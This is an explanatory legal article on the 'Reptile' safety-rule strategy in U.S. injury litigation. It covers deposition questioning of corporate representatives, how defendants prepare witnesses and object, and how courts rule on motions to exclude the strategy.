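Question 7 may be the most useful on the list because the witness has to supply the reason for the rule. Most of the other questions ask the witness to accept the lawyer's words, so the company can later complain that the lawyer twisted the testimony. If the witness answers that brake failures can kill people and the committee needs to hear about them before another one happens, the company has explained the danger, shown that it knew about it, and connected the rule to the plaintiff's injury. Criminal Legal News advises lawyers to get this admission in detail.

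Avoiding the question is awkward for the witness. A representative who doesn't know why the company has a safety rule makes the company look careless about the rule. If the lawyer listed the rule's purpose as a deposition topic, not knowing may also mean the company failed in its duty to prepare the witness.

An open question may let the witness explain the rule in a way that helps the company. The witness might say that the five days help the committee plan its meetings, or that the company deliberately asks more of its engineers than the law does. The Indiana Supreme Court gave similar reasons in *Wright* for not treating a store's manual as the store's view of ordinary care. After a deposition, however, the lawyer has months to look for emails or training slides that give a different reason. Hearing the explanation for the first time at trial would be much worse, because the lawyer would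 have little time to look for evidence against it.

### When the witness doesn't simply agree

If the witness agrees when asked the opening question about needlessly exposing drivers to danger, the lawyer moves on, because such a broad answer is useful mainly for introducing the written procedure.

If the witness disagrees, the lawyer asks when it is acceptable to endanger drivers needlessly, an exchange few companies want on film. Marinakis reports that all but two of the 141 mock jurors her consulting firm surveyed in 2018 agreed that safety should always be a top priority. They had just sat through mock trials about injuries and deaths, which may have made them more inclined to agree, but a witness who rejects the idea outright will probably seem strange to most juries.

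Many witnesses will say "it depends", which is often the most accurate answer and one that defense lawyers train them to give. The lawyer then asks what it depends on, and keeps asking "anything else?" until the witness has nothing to add. Shigley lists this technique, called exhaustion, among those that plaintiffs' lawyers use on company representatives. If the witness mentions cost, the lawyer has a clip of the company weighing safety against money. If the witness mentions something sensible, such as whether a report is credible, the lawyer can build it into a narrower question, like whether the company should look into a dealer's credible report that a car's brakes have failed. That question is less catchy than a general rule, but the answer is closer to the facts.

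The same three answers have different consequences at question 14, about whether the company followed its procedure. Here the lawyer wants a plain yes, admitting the departure. Some lawyers would stop there so the witness can't explain. But Criminal Legal News advises drawing out the company's exact excuses, and a deposition is the time to do it. The lawyer can get the short admission first, so that a clip can end there, and then ask for the reasons.

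A witness who disagrees might say that the five days begin only when an engineer has confirmed the report. The lawyer hands over the procedure and asks where it says that, then asks when else the company counted the days that way. If the text says "any report" and nobody can name another time, the answer will sound invented for the lawsuit. The witness may help the company if the wording is unclear, because a representative can testify to how the company interprets its own documents.

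"It depends" is a more dangerous answer for the plaintiff at this point. The witness might say that engineers must judge which reports are serious enough to send on. The lawyer then asks who made that judgment about the March 3 report, when, on what information, and where they recorded it. If the report sat unread until June, nobody made a judgment and the answer fails. But if an engineer wrote on March 5 that the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal, the company has a real defense. The plaintiff must then persuade jurors that the engineer's judgment was careless, which is a vaguer question than whether the report arrived within five days.

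### How lawyers use the answers later

Under Rule 32(a)(3), a party can use the deposition of an opposing company's representative, officer, director or managing agent "for any purpose". In the Louisiana case, the judge found that the company's chief executive, its head of accounting and a part owner with substantial authority over the business all qualified. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary employee, so a lawyer who wants to play a driver's deposition needs another basis.

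Shigley suggests that lawyers list the 20 most damaging things a representative could admit, then plan questions to get each one as a short, self-contained answer. They can open their evidence with clips of these answers, before the company has called any witnesses. He recommends giving the judge a written explanation of the law beforehand, because many judges rarely see clips used this way. The company can ask to include other relevant parts of the deposition, so leaving out half of an answer is risky.

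In the opening statement, the lawyer can tell jurors what the representative said and compare it with the rule. Some judges also let the lawyer play clips of the deposition then, while others make the lawyer wait until the evidence begins.

If the representative gives a different answer at trial, the lawyer can play the deposition answer. The company could try to avoid this by not bringing the representative to trial, and the Fifth Circuit has said that no rule requires a representative to testify for the company there. But according to an article published by the Federal Bar Association (2013), the same court said that a representative the company does bring to trial shouldn't be able to refuse questions already answered in the deposition by claiming to have no personal knowledge.

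The testimony also helps the plaintiff get to trial. When the carmaker moves for summary judgment, the lawyer's opposing brief can quote its representative on the purpose of the five-day rule and the date the report reached the committee. Criminal Legal News suggests putting such testimony under a heading such as "Uncontested Principles and Standards". A court that holds the company strictly to its representative's testimony won't let it respond with another manager's statement that the rule was optional.

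Most often, the two sides use the video to negotiate. Naar and colleagues expect a plaintiff to take the trucking admission to mediation, where a neutral person helps the parties look for a settlement, and ask for a huge sum. Most courts let the witness explain the answer at trial, so Naar and colleagues go too far in saying that the witness will be unable to contradict or explain it. Still, jurors would have to weigh the explanation against the clip. Husch Blackwell, a firm that defends companies, writes in *Defending the Corporate Representative Deposition* that "nothing will ruin the defense of a case more quickly" than a bad deposition. Firms that sell witness preparation have a reason to say so, but Shigley, on the plaintiffs' side, also values these depositions and tells lawyers never to agree to cancel one.

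In an article on product cases, Rochlin, Moberg and colleagues warn that other plaintiffs may use a filmed deposition for years, so a company that sells the same product to millions of people also has to consider later lawsuits. Plaintiffs could use the carmaker's explanation of its five-day rule in suits over other models and other accidents, including some in which its engineers sent the report on time.

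## How do defendants prepare for and answer these questions?

Plaintiffs can use a filmed deposition for years, so companies have good reason to prepare witnesses for questions beyond the facts of the accident. Defense lawyers complain that too many witnesses arrive ready to discuss only those facts, then agree within minutes that safety always comes first.

### Why do witnesses agree so readily?

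The early questions sound obvious, and a witness who refuses to agree sounds callous. In *Outsmarting the Lizard*, Minnesota defense lawyers Crawford and Johnson write that the plaintiff's lawyer wants a rule so clear that a trucking company's safety director would have to be stupid or dishonest to dispute it. Most lawyers tell witnesses to keep answers short, say yes or no where possible, and volunteer nothing. Crawford and Johnson think this advice makes matters worse. A witness who follows it lets the plaintiff's lawyer do all the talking.

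Each yes also makes it harder to say no to the next question. Kanasky says this is because people instinctively accept that safety is good and danger is bad, and because a run of easy questions creates "cognitive momentum", in which the witness expects the next question to be easy too and keeps agreeing. He warns that if the witness resists, the lawyer may become hostile, laugh in disbelief or pretend not to understand, hoping the witness will get angry, give in or start making excuses.

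Much of this fits what trial lawyers report, but some of it is doubtful. Kanasky says that witnesses can't concentrate on one question at a time because technology has "caused the brain to evolve into a multi-tasking organ", but brains don't evolve that fast. He also stands to gain from his advice, because he works for a consulting firm, Courtroom Sciences, and his paper ends by telling defense lawyers to hire a consultant with doctoral training in psychology or neuropsychology to prepare their witnesses.

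### Re-priming

Kanasky wants defense lawyers to influence the jurors as well. He argues that if the plaintiff's lawyer keeps mentioning safety and danger during jury selection, this primes jurors to believe those themes more readily in the opening statement. In psychology, priming means that exposure to one thing affects how a person responds to something later.

Kanasky's remedy is "re-priming", which means giving jurors a competing idea before the trial begins. If the plaintiff's lawyer has asked who thinks doctors should always put safety first, Kanasky would have the defense lawyer ask who thinks a doctor's real priority is "to treat every patient as a unique individual". He says asking jurors to focus on the law or the science is less effective.

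The idea suits medicine because patients differ and jurors know it. The delivery company's lawyer would have a harder time finding an equivalent. The lawyer could ask who thinks a depot manager should treat every morning as unique, but the company requires a brake check so that nobody has to decide each morning whether the brakes need one.

Kanasky gives similar advice for the opening statement. He says that denying the plaintiff's accusations one by one repeats them, so the defense should start with another cause or with the plaintiff's own conduct. The delivery company might begin with the pedestrian stepping into the road while looking at a phone. If the evidence for that is weak, jurors may think the company is blaming the person it hurt.

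In *Discovering the Reptile*, Moffett and Wasick apply re-priming to written discovery. In one of their cases, a train passenger argued with another passenger, who shot him. The wounded passenger asked the train operator to admit that it had done nothing to warn him of earlier crime. Moffett and Wasick denied this and added that the operator had not warned him that starting an argument with another passenger might end in a shooting. The answer gives the operator's side of the story but doesn't say whether the operator had warned anyone about crime. Moffett and Wasick acknowledge that a court can treat an improper response as an admission.

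### What can a witness say instead of yes?

Crawford and Johnson's first rule for witnesses is never to say "yes". If a witness has no choice but to agree, they recommend answering in a complete sentence that restates the question. They also advise holding a mock deposition at least a day before the real one. Tyson & Mendes, a defense firm, recommends role-play too. It also wants witnesses to be well rested and take breaks, because tired people agree more easily.

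A witness can start by saying that the answer depends on the circumstances. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer asks the carmaker's representative, "If you get a report of brake loss, the safest thing is to warn every owner that day, isn't it?" The representative could answer, "It depends on what the report says and whether we can confirm it." This keeps the company from endorsing a course of action before anyone has mentioned the facts. Kanasky says that a plaintiff's lawyer won't want to ask what it depends on, because the witness could then explain. But Shigley teaches plaintiffs' lawyers to ask exactly that. A witness who can't name any circumstances will look worse than one who simply agreed.

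Absolute statements are easier to reject, because one exception is enough. If the lawyer asks whether violating a safety rule is never prudent, Crawford and Johnson suggest that the witness describe a man driving his pregnant wife to the hospital who turns left on a red light after seeing that no traffic is coming. The example refutes "never", but it also lets the lawyer ask what emergency kept the depot from checking the brakes. Another of their sample answers, that chopping potatoes for dinner is a safety risk, could sound flippant in a case about a death.

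The witness may do better to separate the company's goal from the legal minimum. Asked whether the carmaker broke its own safety standard, the representative could say, "We missed the five-day deadline we set for ourselves. The regulations don't set one, and we wanted to be quicker than they require." This answer admits the missed deadline and preserves the argument Wal-Mart won with in Indiana. *Keep Reptile Theory out of the Courtroom* (Kott, Mantell and McSkimming, 2020) cites two federal rulings that support the distinction. In litigation over Ethicon's pelvic implants, the judge wrote that liability is "not predicated on a company's compliance with its own credos or rules". In litigation over Tylenol, the judge rejected an expert's attempt to rely on the defendant's credo because the credo set a higher standard than the law.

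The company must check that the rule is stricter than the regulations before a witness says so under oath. Even if it is, some jurors will think the company is using minimum compliance as an excuse. The representative should also avoid discussing what reasonable care requires, since the carmaker's lawyer may want to argue later that this is for the jury to decide.

A witness can also explain the judgment behind a rule. If the lawyer asks why an engineer held back a report, the representative might say, "Our engineers screen reports so that the committee sees the dangerous ones first." This gives jurors a safety reason for holding the report back. The answer fails if nobody screened this report, and it can backfire if the real reason was money, since Viscusi's mock jurors treated companies harshly when they had weighed safety against cost.

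Finally, once the plaintiff's lawyer has finished, the company's lawyer can question the witness to bring out the company's safety record. The carmaker's lawyer might ask how many brake reports reached the committee on time that year, and the representative might answer, "211 out of 214." Kanasky prefers to save explanations for this stage, because a witness who forces them in under hostile questioning looks defensive. Crawford and Johnson disagree and tell witnesses to work the company's message into every answer where it might fit.

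A good record can draw attention to the exceptions, and the plaintiff's lawyer will ask about the other two late reports. Kott and colleagues argue that judges should exclude claims that a company generally puts profits first, because lawyers usually can't use a defendant's character to prove what it did on a particular occasion. A company that presents itself as generally careful may lose that protection and have to answer questions about other accidents.

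Referring to company policies carries a similar risk. Gorrie and Wiegard (2023), in *Crikey!!! Where's Steve Irwin When You Need Him?*, imagine a worker on a building site dropping a screwdriver that hits a pedestrian. The lawyer asks the contractor's representative whether having no written policy on using hand tools near the edge endangers the public. One answer they suggest is "The company has policies, and we train on them." The lawyer's obvious next question is which policy covers screwdrivers.

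Qualified answers make the most sense when a question is too vague to answer accurately, and work much less well when the facts are plain. Tyson & Mendes suggest that a witness accused of seeing a danger and failing to act could reply, "What do you mean by 'failed'?" That reply is unlikely to help if the line for the brake check is blank, because jurors will know what the lawyer means.

### Should the defense talk about "acceptable risk"?

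Defense advisers disagree about whether a witness should say some risk is acceptable. One of Crawford and Johnson's sample answers is that every decision is a calculation, and one from Tyson & Mendes is that driving always involves some risk. Both answers are true and fit Hand's formula for negligence.

A defense adviser writing on JD Supra has moved away from arguing that some risk is acceptable. The post cites data showing that 91% of people think products should be 100% safe for all consumers. Nobody lives by that standard, and the adviser points out that even jurors who endorse it will accept the risk of driving home. But when an injured person is sitting in the courtroom, talk of acceptable risk can sound like a claim that the injury was acceptable. Ball and Keenan expected to benefit from this, writing that the defense's mantra is virtually always "Give danger a pass."

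The adviser recommends talking about a "zone of control" instead. The company takes responsibility for what is inside the zone and accepts no risk to safety there, while dangers it can't control are outside the zone. The delivery company could say it controls its vans and its drivers' training, but not ice on the road or a pedestrian who runs out between parked cars.

This sounds more positive, but it is a poor defense for a company that broke its own rule. Brake checks are within the company's control, and a manager who says the company accepts no risk there has nearly endorsed Ball and Keenan's slogan that the second-safest choice is always negligent. Another sample answer from Tyson & Mendes avoids both problems. It agrees that "we should take reasonable precautions to protect the community", which commits the company to roughly what the jury instruction requires and doesn't sound like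 a defense of danger.

### Do qualified answers look evasive?

Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that a witness who keeps qualifying answers looks evasive, especially on film. Crawford and Johnson reproduce part of a real deposition that shows the problem, although they present it as a success. The lawyer asked a trucking company's safety director whether drivers who regularly broke the federal limits on working hours increased the risk of drowsy driving. He said he couldn't answer that. He conceded that the drivers weren't complying, but said one person might drive 12 hours without fatigue while another might be tired after 10.

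As Crawford and Johnson say, the plaintiff's lawyer didn't get the yes he wanted. But he got testimony he could use to suggest that the person in charge of safety couldn't say whether overworked drivers were more dangerous.

Complaints about hedging are older than the Reptile strategy. *Abusive deposition tactics frustrate the truth finding process in litigation* (Prison Legal News, 2007) reproduces an exchange in which a witness said he wasn't sure of a question's intent. The plaintiff's lawyer told him that he didn't have to think about that and only had to answer honestly. That would be an effective reply to a witness trained by Kanasky, because his method teaches witnesses to work out the motive behind a question before answering it.

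A reader of an ethics column from the law firm Stinson described a similar witness. The witness said she didn't know what "review and approve" meant, she sometimes read the documents, and she couldn't remember whether she had read them this time. The reader was sure that her lawyer had coached her and predicted that her memory would improve before trial. A jury might reach the same conclusion, but neither example shows how jurors react.

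Coaching also has ethical limits. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organization, advised in *Formal Opinion 508* (2023) that failing to prepare a witness competently can violate a lawyer's duties, but that some kinds of preparation are clearly improper. ABA Journal's *Do this, not that, when preparing witnesses and during testimony* quotes the opinion's examples of misconduct during testimony, including winking at a witness, passing notes and kicking a witness under the table. A lawyer may help a witness find an accurate way to say "it depends", but "never say yes" is harder to defend when the truthful answer is yes. That may be why Crawford and Johnson allow a witness to agree in a full sentence.

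The defense side offers little evidence that the training works. Kanasky says that jurors widely accept qualified answers as authentic and reasonable, but gives no data. *Reptile Brain Strategy*, by IMS Legal Strategies, also a trial consultancy, calls preparation essential. Proskauer's *Be Smarter Than a Lizard* (2023) recommends training witnesses to give details and avoid "clean admissions", also without evidence that it helps. Crawford and Johnson's transcripts show that a witness can avoid saying yes, but not whether the company paid less as a result.

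The little data available gives some reason for caution, since Marinakis's survey of mock jurors suggests that a witness who quibbles about putting safety first starts at a disadvantage. Researchers could test Kanasky's claim directly by filming an actor giving the same deposition with plain admissions, with hedged answers, and with admissions followed by an explanation, then showing each version to different mock jurors. This would also show whether a witness gains anything by refusing to agree, or only by explaining.

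### Objections during the deposition

A company's lawyer can object to a question, but the witness usually still has to answer it. D.C. Bar's *Tools for Truth Against Deposition Obstructionism* quotes the federal rule, which allows a lawyer to tell a witness not to answer only to protect a privilege, enforce a court-ordered limit, or ask the court to stop or limit an abusive deposition. So the delivery company's lawyer can't tell the witness not to answer the question about needlessly endangering the public just because it is a trap.

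An objection to form challenges the way a lawyer has phrased a question, for example because the question is vague or assumes a disputed fact. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a party that doesn't make this objection at the deposition loses it. Saying "I object to the form of the question" is normally enough, and the other lawyer can ask what the problem is.

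The objection must be short and must not suggest an answer. "Objection, vague" may be acceptable, but a lawyer who says "Objection, that would depend on what the driver knew" is telling the witness what to say. The American Association for Justice, an organization of plaintiffs' lawyers, says that courts take two contradictory approaches to how lawyers should state objections, so the safe wording depends on the court. Tyson & Mendes advises objecting on the record to "reptile theory tactics", which alerts the judge who later reads the transcript. But the witness also hears that the question is a trick, and some judges may consider that coaching.

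Defendants can also object to hypothetical questions because ordinary witnesses testify about what they saw and did, and technical opinions normally come from experts. A driver can say whether he checked the brakes, but the company can object if the lawyer asks him what a careful driver should do in five imagined situations.

The company can also object to questions that call for a legal conclusion. In another deposition that Crawford and Johnson reproduce, the plaintiff's lawyer asked a trucking company's owner whether the law held truck drivers to a higher standard of care because their trucks were dangerous. The company's lawyer objected that this misstated the law, and the owner suggested asking the people who wrote the law. The objection wouldn't have helped if the plaintiff's lawyer had asked whether the company followed its own procedure, because that is a question of fact.

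### Limits on topics and protective orders

Before a deposition begins, the company can object to the topics its corporate representative would have to cover. When a plaintiff who had fallen wanted a representative to testify about a company's "opinions of liability", Moffett and Wasick objected that liability was for the jury to decide and that the plaintiff was seeking the defense's legal thinking. Courts sometimes agree with such objections. In a patent case described in Fredrikson's *Corporate Witness Not Required to Testify Regarding Legal Validity Arguments*, a magistrate judge excused Polaris Industries from providing a witness on the facts behind one of its legal arguments.

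If the lawyers can't agree, the company can ask for a protective order. Under Rule 26(c), a federal judge may limit discovery for good cause to protect someone from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense. Two magistrate judges ruled differently when defendants used this rule against Reptile questions.

In *Estate of McNamara v. Navar* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, 2020), a truck driver and his employer faced a wrongful death suit after a collision on a toll road. They asked the judge to forbid deposition questions about the existence and purpose of "safety rules". The plaintiff replied only that such questions were permissible and could produce useful information, without saying what. The judge granted the order. He reasoned that the driver was not an expert, that a deposition is for discovering facts, and that hypothetical questions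 seek opinions.

In *Caging the Reptile* (2021), the firm Franklin & Prokopik hopes that the decision will start a broader movement against these tactics in depositions. The firm thinks they do the most damage there, because plaintiffs quote the answers at mediation to get larger settlements. But the reasoning about lay opinions is hard to apply to a corporate representative, who has to give the company's positions as well as facts. A better-prepared plaintiff could also explain that the purpose of a brake-check rule helps show that the company could foresee the harm.

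A Virginia case went mostly the other way. Kimberly Beach sued Costco over an injury in a store's parking lot, and Costco asked the court to bar all of her proposed questions to its representatives. In *Beach v. Costco Wholesale Corporation* (2019), Magistrate Judge Hoppe refused to ban Reptile questions. He was inclined to agree with Beach that nobody could tell what such a ban would forbid, and he worried that it would let Costco refuse to answer relevant questions.

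Costco also argued that under Virginia law a company's private rules don't set its duty to others. Hoppe replied that this concerned what a jury could see at trial, not what Beach could learn beforehand, and that she might use the policies simply to ask what employees had done that day. He limited her to policies in force on the date of the injury and, if Costco had policies specific to the parking lot, to those. But Costco had to hand them over within 14 days, so Beach got the documents that mattered most.

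Judges expect a company that wants to block a deposition to show that it would cause a specific harm. In *Hardy v. Bhupinder Singh* (2025), a federal case in Nevada over a fatal truck crash, the defendant company's owner had already testified as its representative. The company argued that deposing him again as an individual would only repeat that testimony. The judge allowed the deposition, partly because a new expert report raised questions that nobody had yet asked him.

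Defendants can use even a failed request, or the deposition itself, to warn the judge about what may happen at trial. In a Florida case described in Winston & Strawn's *Combating Reptilian Tactics*, the defendants used the plaintiff's deposition questions about safety to support a motion in limine, and the judge banned Reptile questions and arguments at trial.

### Admitting fault

A company can make the safety questions matter less by admitting that it was negligent. If the delivery company concedes before trial that it should not have sent out the van, jurors no longer have to decide whether it was careless. Its lawyer can then argue that the manual, the blank log and the manager's deposition don't help prove anything still in dispute and would mainly anger the jurors. The trial would be about the pedestrian's injuries and how much the company should pay for them. Crawford and Johnson write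 that defendants almost always admit liability when the broken rule is clear-cut, as when a trucker drives while very drunk.

A partial admission achieves less. If the company admits that it skipped the check but claims that working brakes wouldn't have stopped the van in time, jurors still need evidence about the brakes. A claim for punitive damages keeps the manager's state of mind in dispute, so an email telling drivers to skip the check would still be relevant. And a judge may still let the plaintiff explain how the accident happened, so that jurors know what caused the injury.

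Trucking companies in some states have another reason to accept responsibility. Once a company agrees that it must pay for its driver's negligence, many courts dismiss separate claims that it hired, trained or supervised the driver badly. This can make most of the safety director's testimony irrelevant. Courts often make an exception when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages.

In return, the company gives up its chance of winning outright. The delivery company might accept that loss if its log is blank and its manager has already said on video that the check prevents deaths. The carmaker has more to lose, because it sold the same model to thousands of other people, and their lawyers would study anything it admitted.

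## What do judges allow and forbid?

A company that doesn't admit fault can file a motion in limine asking the judge to keep the Reptile strategy out of the trial. These motions are now so common that James Peterson, a federal judge in the Western District of Wisconsin, called them "something of a fad among defense attorneys" in *Furdge v. Wedig* (2022).

Lawyers who have surveyed the rulings disagree about which side usually wins. Haines and Maalouf, two New Hampshire plaintiffs' lawyers, wrote in a 2022 survey that courts across the country routinely deny these motions. Winston & Strawn, which advises defendants, wrote in 2024 that recent decisions on balance favored exclusion. Bexis (2019), who writes for a blog that sides with drug and device makers, listed dozens of orders granting the motions, 30 of them from California trial courts, but conceded that most courts won't ban the strategy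 outright. The surveys conflict partly because lawyers count different things as a win. Many orders granting a motion forbid only arguments that were already improper before Ball and Keenan wrote their book.

### The arguments for a ban and the answers to them

Defense lawyers first object that safety rules replace the legal standard of care. A juror who has heard for a week that a company must never needlessly endanger anyone may find the company negligent even if it was reasonably careful, because it could have been safer. The Kansas Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Castleberry v. DeBrot* (2018), a malpractice case that Bexis describes. The plaintiff's lawyer had presented the jury's decision as a choice between "safe medicine or unsafe medicine". The court held that this was an error because it invited jurors to decide based on the kind of medicine they wanted instead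 of the evidence and the law.

Plaintiffs' lawyers answer that reasonable care is about safety. Haines and Maalouf define it as following the basic safety rules that suit the situation, though *Wright* shows that this goes further than the law does. In *Defeating Reptile Theory Motions in Limine*, published in Verdict Magazine, the Georgia lawyer Kurt Kastorf replies to doctors who say that medicine has standards of care but no safety rules. He points out that hospitals put sharps in special containers and lock up drugs, and that doctors wash their hands. His argument holds for concrete precautions like these, and would hold for a brake check, but it doesn't justify telling jurors that a company had to choose the safest option available.

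Defense lawyers' second argument is that talk of danger to the community appeals to jurors' self-interest, and they quote Ball and Keenan's book to support it. A brief from a 2015 Florida case, excerpted by Temple Law, includes the book's advice to give jurors a personal reason to care about the result, because "a defense verdict will further imperil them".

Haines and Maalouf reply that the strategy can't inflame jurors' passions, because a reptile's survival instinct is a rational response to danger. That argument depends on the same mistaken brain science as the book. Their better argument comes from the law of foreseeability. Jurors have to consider what harm a careful company would have foreseen, and the delivery company could have foreseen that a van with bad brakes might hit anybody. That is a good reason to let the depot manager testify about the danger to other people, but not to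 let the lawyer tell jurors that a large award will protect their own children.

Finally, defendants argue that the strategy evades the ban on golden rule arguments. Plaintiffs' lawyers deny this and add that the ban is narrower than defendants claim. According to Verdict Magazine, the ban applies only to damages in Georgia, because jurors have to value the plaintiff's losses, not their own. A lawyer there could ask jurors what they would expect of a delivery company, but not how much money they would want for a broken hip.

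In *Roman v. MSL Capital* (2019), a federal judge in California excluded Reptile arguments as golden rule arguments. The defendants' motion described them as arguments that ask jurors to put themselves in the shoes of a "reasonable person". That description is too broad, because the standard California instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and it is hard to see how they could do that without imagining themselves as one.

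### Why many judges refuse a blanket ban

Judges have reason to be cautious about motions in limine because they must rule before seeing the evidence in context. In *Woodman v. NPAS Solutions, LLC* (2025), a case about debt-collection calls, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada gave the usual federal test. A judge should exclude evidence before trial only if it is inadmissible "on all potential grounds", and should otherwise wait. Under this test, a judge probably wouldn't exclude the delivery company's manual, even if jurors might misuse it, because it could also show that the company knew the dangers of bad brakes. A trial strategy is even harder to exclude because it isn't evidence.

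Judges who refuse to exclude Reptile arguments often cite *Baxter v. Anderson* (2017). Nicole Baxter was hurt in a collision in Louisiana in 2015 and sued a trucking company and an insurer, which asked Judge John deGravelles to exclude all Reptile testimony, arguments and exhibits. According to Lexplug's case summary, he refused because they hadn't identified any words or evidence that he could assess and were asking him to rule on "abstract and generalized hypotheticals".

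DeGravelles also thought the defendants had misunderstood the law. He wrote that jurors deciding negligence could consider safety rules, what else the defendant could have done, and whether it had "needlessly endangered the public". Defense lawyers train witnesses to resist almost exactly that phrase. He allowed golden rule arguments about liability, but not about damages. He also allowed lawyers to call the jury the conscience of the community, unless they did it to stir up prejudice, for example by setting local people against an outsider. He promised to instruct jurors not to decide out of passion, and said he would rule on specific objections at trial.

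In *Kieffaber v. Ethicon* (2021), a federal judge in Kansas reasoned that courts already have rules of evidence, rules of procedure and codes of conduct for lawyers. The judge would sustain an objection if the plaintiff's lawyers broke one of these, "not because counsel's conduct is reptilian but because it violates the foregoing rules" (quoted in Haines and Maalouf). On this view, whether an argument is proper doesn't depend on whether the lawyer learned it from Ball and Keenan's book.

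In *Furdge*, Judge Peterson refused to ban Reptile arguments because the theory was so vaguely defined that he would have "no idea how to enforce" a ban. The defendants were two police officers who, without a warrant, had entered the house where Keonte Furdge was staying and held him at gunpoint. They also asked Peterson to exclude golden rule arguments, and he agreed, since an order not to ask jurors to put themselves in Furdge's position is easy to follow. For Reptile arguments, he wrote, telling the jury to decide on the evidence would have to be enough.

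*Furdge* is a weak precedent for suits about company manuals. Peterson had already ruled that the officers violated Furdge's rights, so the jurors were deciding only compensatory damages and were at no risk of confusing a safety rule with the standard of care.

A broad ban can also prevent plaintiffs from describing what happened to them. In *Tijerina v. Alaska Airlines* (2024), the plaintiff said she couldn't present her claim of a hostile work environment without referring to safety at work. The federal judge in San Diego found it unclear "exactly what arguments might fall" within the airline's request and left the matter to objections at trial, according to Winston & Strawn. Other judges have objected to such bans on principle. Haines and Maalouf quote a 2018 North Dakota decision, *Novotny v. Weatherford*, in which the court said that excluding the strategies in any one book would unnecessarily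 restrain the practice of law.

### What did judges forbid when they granted a ban?

Many judges have still granted these motions. Epstein, in *Reptiles in the Courtroom*, finds it remarkable that a series of published orders tell lawyers to keep the theory out. One of the broadest recent examples is *Scardasis v. Wal-Mart* (2023), the Florida case in which the defendants relied on the plaintiff's deposition questions. The judge's ban extended to questions, evidence and argument about the general safety of the community. Winston & Strawn reports that the defendants had also argued that the strategy would encourage jurors to disregard Florida's standard instructions, which tell them to decide based on the evidence and the law, not bias or fear.

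The ruling was short, and it is open to Peterson's objection. A lawyer bound by it would know not to tell jurors that their verdict could make the community safer, but might not know whether it allows asking a store manager why employees have to guard a spill. That question is about safety and customers in general, but it is also an ordinary way to show that the store could foresee a fall.

Some rulings against the strategy are much narrower than they look. Winston & Strawn cites *Griffin v. Pet Sense, LLC* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, as an example of a court willing to bar it. Johnny Griffin had sued over a slippery surface outside a pet store. The order shows that he had already agreed not to ask jurors to put themselves in his shoes or to tell them they must protect themselves and the community by punishing the defendants. He objected to anything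 wider, and Judge Kristine Baker forbade only the two arguments he had agreed not to make.

Defense lawyers can also describe a ruling as worse for their side than it was. Bexis calls Costco "entirely unsuccessful" in *Beach*, although Magistrate Judge Hoppe limited which Costco policies the plaintiff could request.

The San Mateo County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings on Motions in Limine and Other Matters* (2026) show how a judge can grant a motion like this and still leave the plaintiff plenty of room to argue. In a case involving a limestone supplier, Judge Nancy Fineman prohibited arguments that a defendant's conduct threatens the community's safety, golden rule arguments, and any statement that the jury is the conscience or voice of the community. On that last point, deGravelles took the opposite view in *Baxter*. But she refused to bar a vigorous closing argument, and she didn't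 forbid the lawyers to mention safety or safety rules. The same day, she denied another defense motion, about undisclosed evidence, because it was too general to rule on. The rulings were tentative, and the parties had two days to contest them.

Some judges have banned particular words. Bexis lists a 2018 order from Washington State that excluded references to "dangerous", "unsafe" and "safety violations", and a 2019 order in a Wisconsin hospital case that prohibited "patient safety" and "safer alternatives". Many of the strictest orders come from medical cases, where experts have to explain the standard of care, so a simple safety rule competes with their testimony. A trucking company or a shop has less reason to argue that "safety" is a misleading word for what it owes the public.

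Even in medicine, the result depends a good deal on the judge. In *Biglow v. Eidenberg* (2016), the trial judge stopped the plaintiff from referring to a doctor's duty "not to needlessly endanger a patient". The Kansas Court of Appeals thought patient safety was arguably relevant, but upheld the order because the trial judge had reasonably decided the phrase could mislead the jury about the law. Appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on such questions, so two judges in the same state can rule in opposite ways and both be upheld.

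For a plaintiff relying on a company manual, the most important question is whether an order excluding safety rules covers the company's own. In *Woulard v. Greenwood Motor Lines* (2019), a federal judge in Mississippi excluded "non-specific 'safety rules'", even during jury selection, after the plaintiff did not oppose the request. He also excluded third parties' safety guidelines until the plaintiff could show, outside the jury's presence, how they were relevant. The delivery company's rule is specific and comes from its own manual, so an order like this probably wouldn't exclude it. The company would instead have to argue that the rule requires more than reasonable care, an argument that works better in New York than in most states.

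### What stays forbidden under any label?

Judges who disagree about the Reptile strategy mostly agree about a few arguments. In the pedestrian's case, the lawyer should expect trouble for any of these:

- Making a golden rule argument about damages.
- Telling jurors to find for the pedestrian, or to award more, because the verdict will keep them or their families safe.
- Asking jurors to punish the company when the judge hasn't allowed a claim for punitive damages.
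- Turning jurors against the company because it comes from somewhere else.
- Telling jurors that the law requires the safest possible conduct.

Asking the jury to "send a message" is harder to classify. In *Brooks v. Caterpillar* (2017), a federal judge in Kentucky treated Reptile arguments as a version of this request and ruled that the plaintiffs couldn't say they had sued to promote community safety. Verdict Magazine distinguishes between using an oversized award to send a message to a whole industry and telling one defendant that it has to pay for the harm it did. It cites a 1989 federal appeals decision that found no error where the plaintiff's lawyer asked the jury to send a message but made clear that compensatory damages alone would send it. The delivery company's lawyer would still object, because jurors may not notice the difference.

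Defendants do better when they object to particular arguments like these. Bexis tells them not to file motions that give the judge nothing objective to consider, because such motions lose and create bad precedent. If the delivery company asks the judge to exclude "the Reptile strategy", it risks the answer the defendants got in *Baxter*. It could instead quote a deposition in which the pedestrian's lawyer asked the manager whether skipped checks put every family in town at risk. It could then ask the judge to forbid that question and any similar argument in closing, so that both the judge and the lawyer would know exactly what was prohibited. A request to forbid all mention of the brake-check rule would be just as precise but much harder to win, because the rule is ordinary evidence of what a careful company does.

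Judges deal with much of what remains through jury instructions. In *Dorman v. Anne Arundel Medical Center* (2018), the hospital asked the court to bar questions such as whether it is a doctor's job "to keep the patients safe". A federal judge in Maryland denied the motion but said he would instruct the jury on the standard of care, and warned both sides not to stretch liability beyond his instructions. If the pedestrian's lawyer told jurors that the second-safest choice is always negligent, the company could object that this contradicted the instruction, and the judge could tell the jurors to disregard it.

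Defense lawyers can also explain the strategy to the jury themselves, without the judge having to define it. In *Ramirez v. Welch* (2018), a Texas appeals court found nothing wrong with a closing argument in which the defense lawyer explained "the plaintiff's lawyer's trick called the reptile theory".

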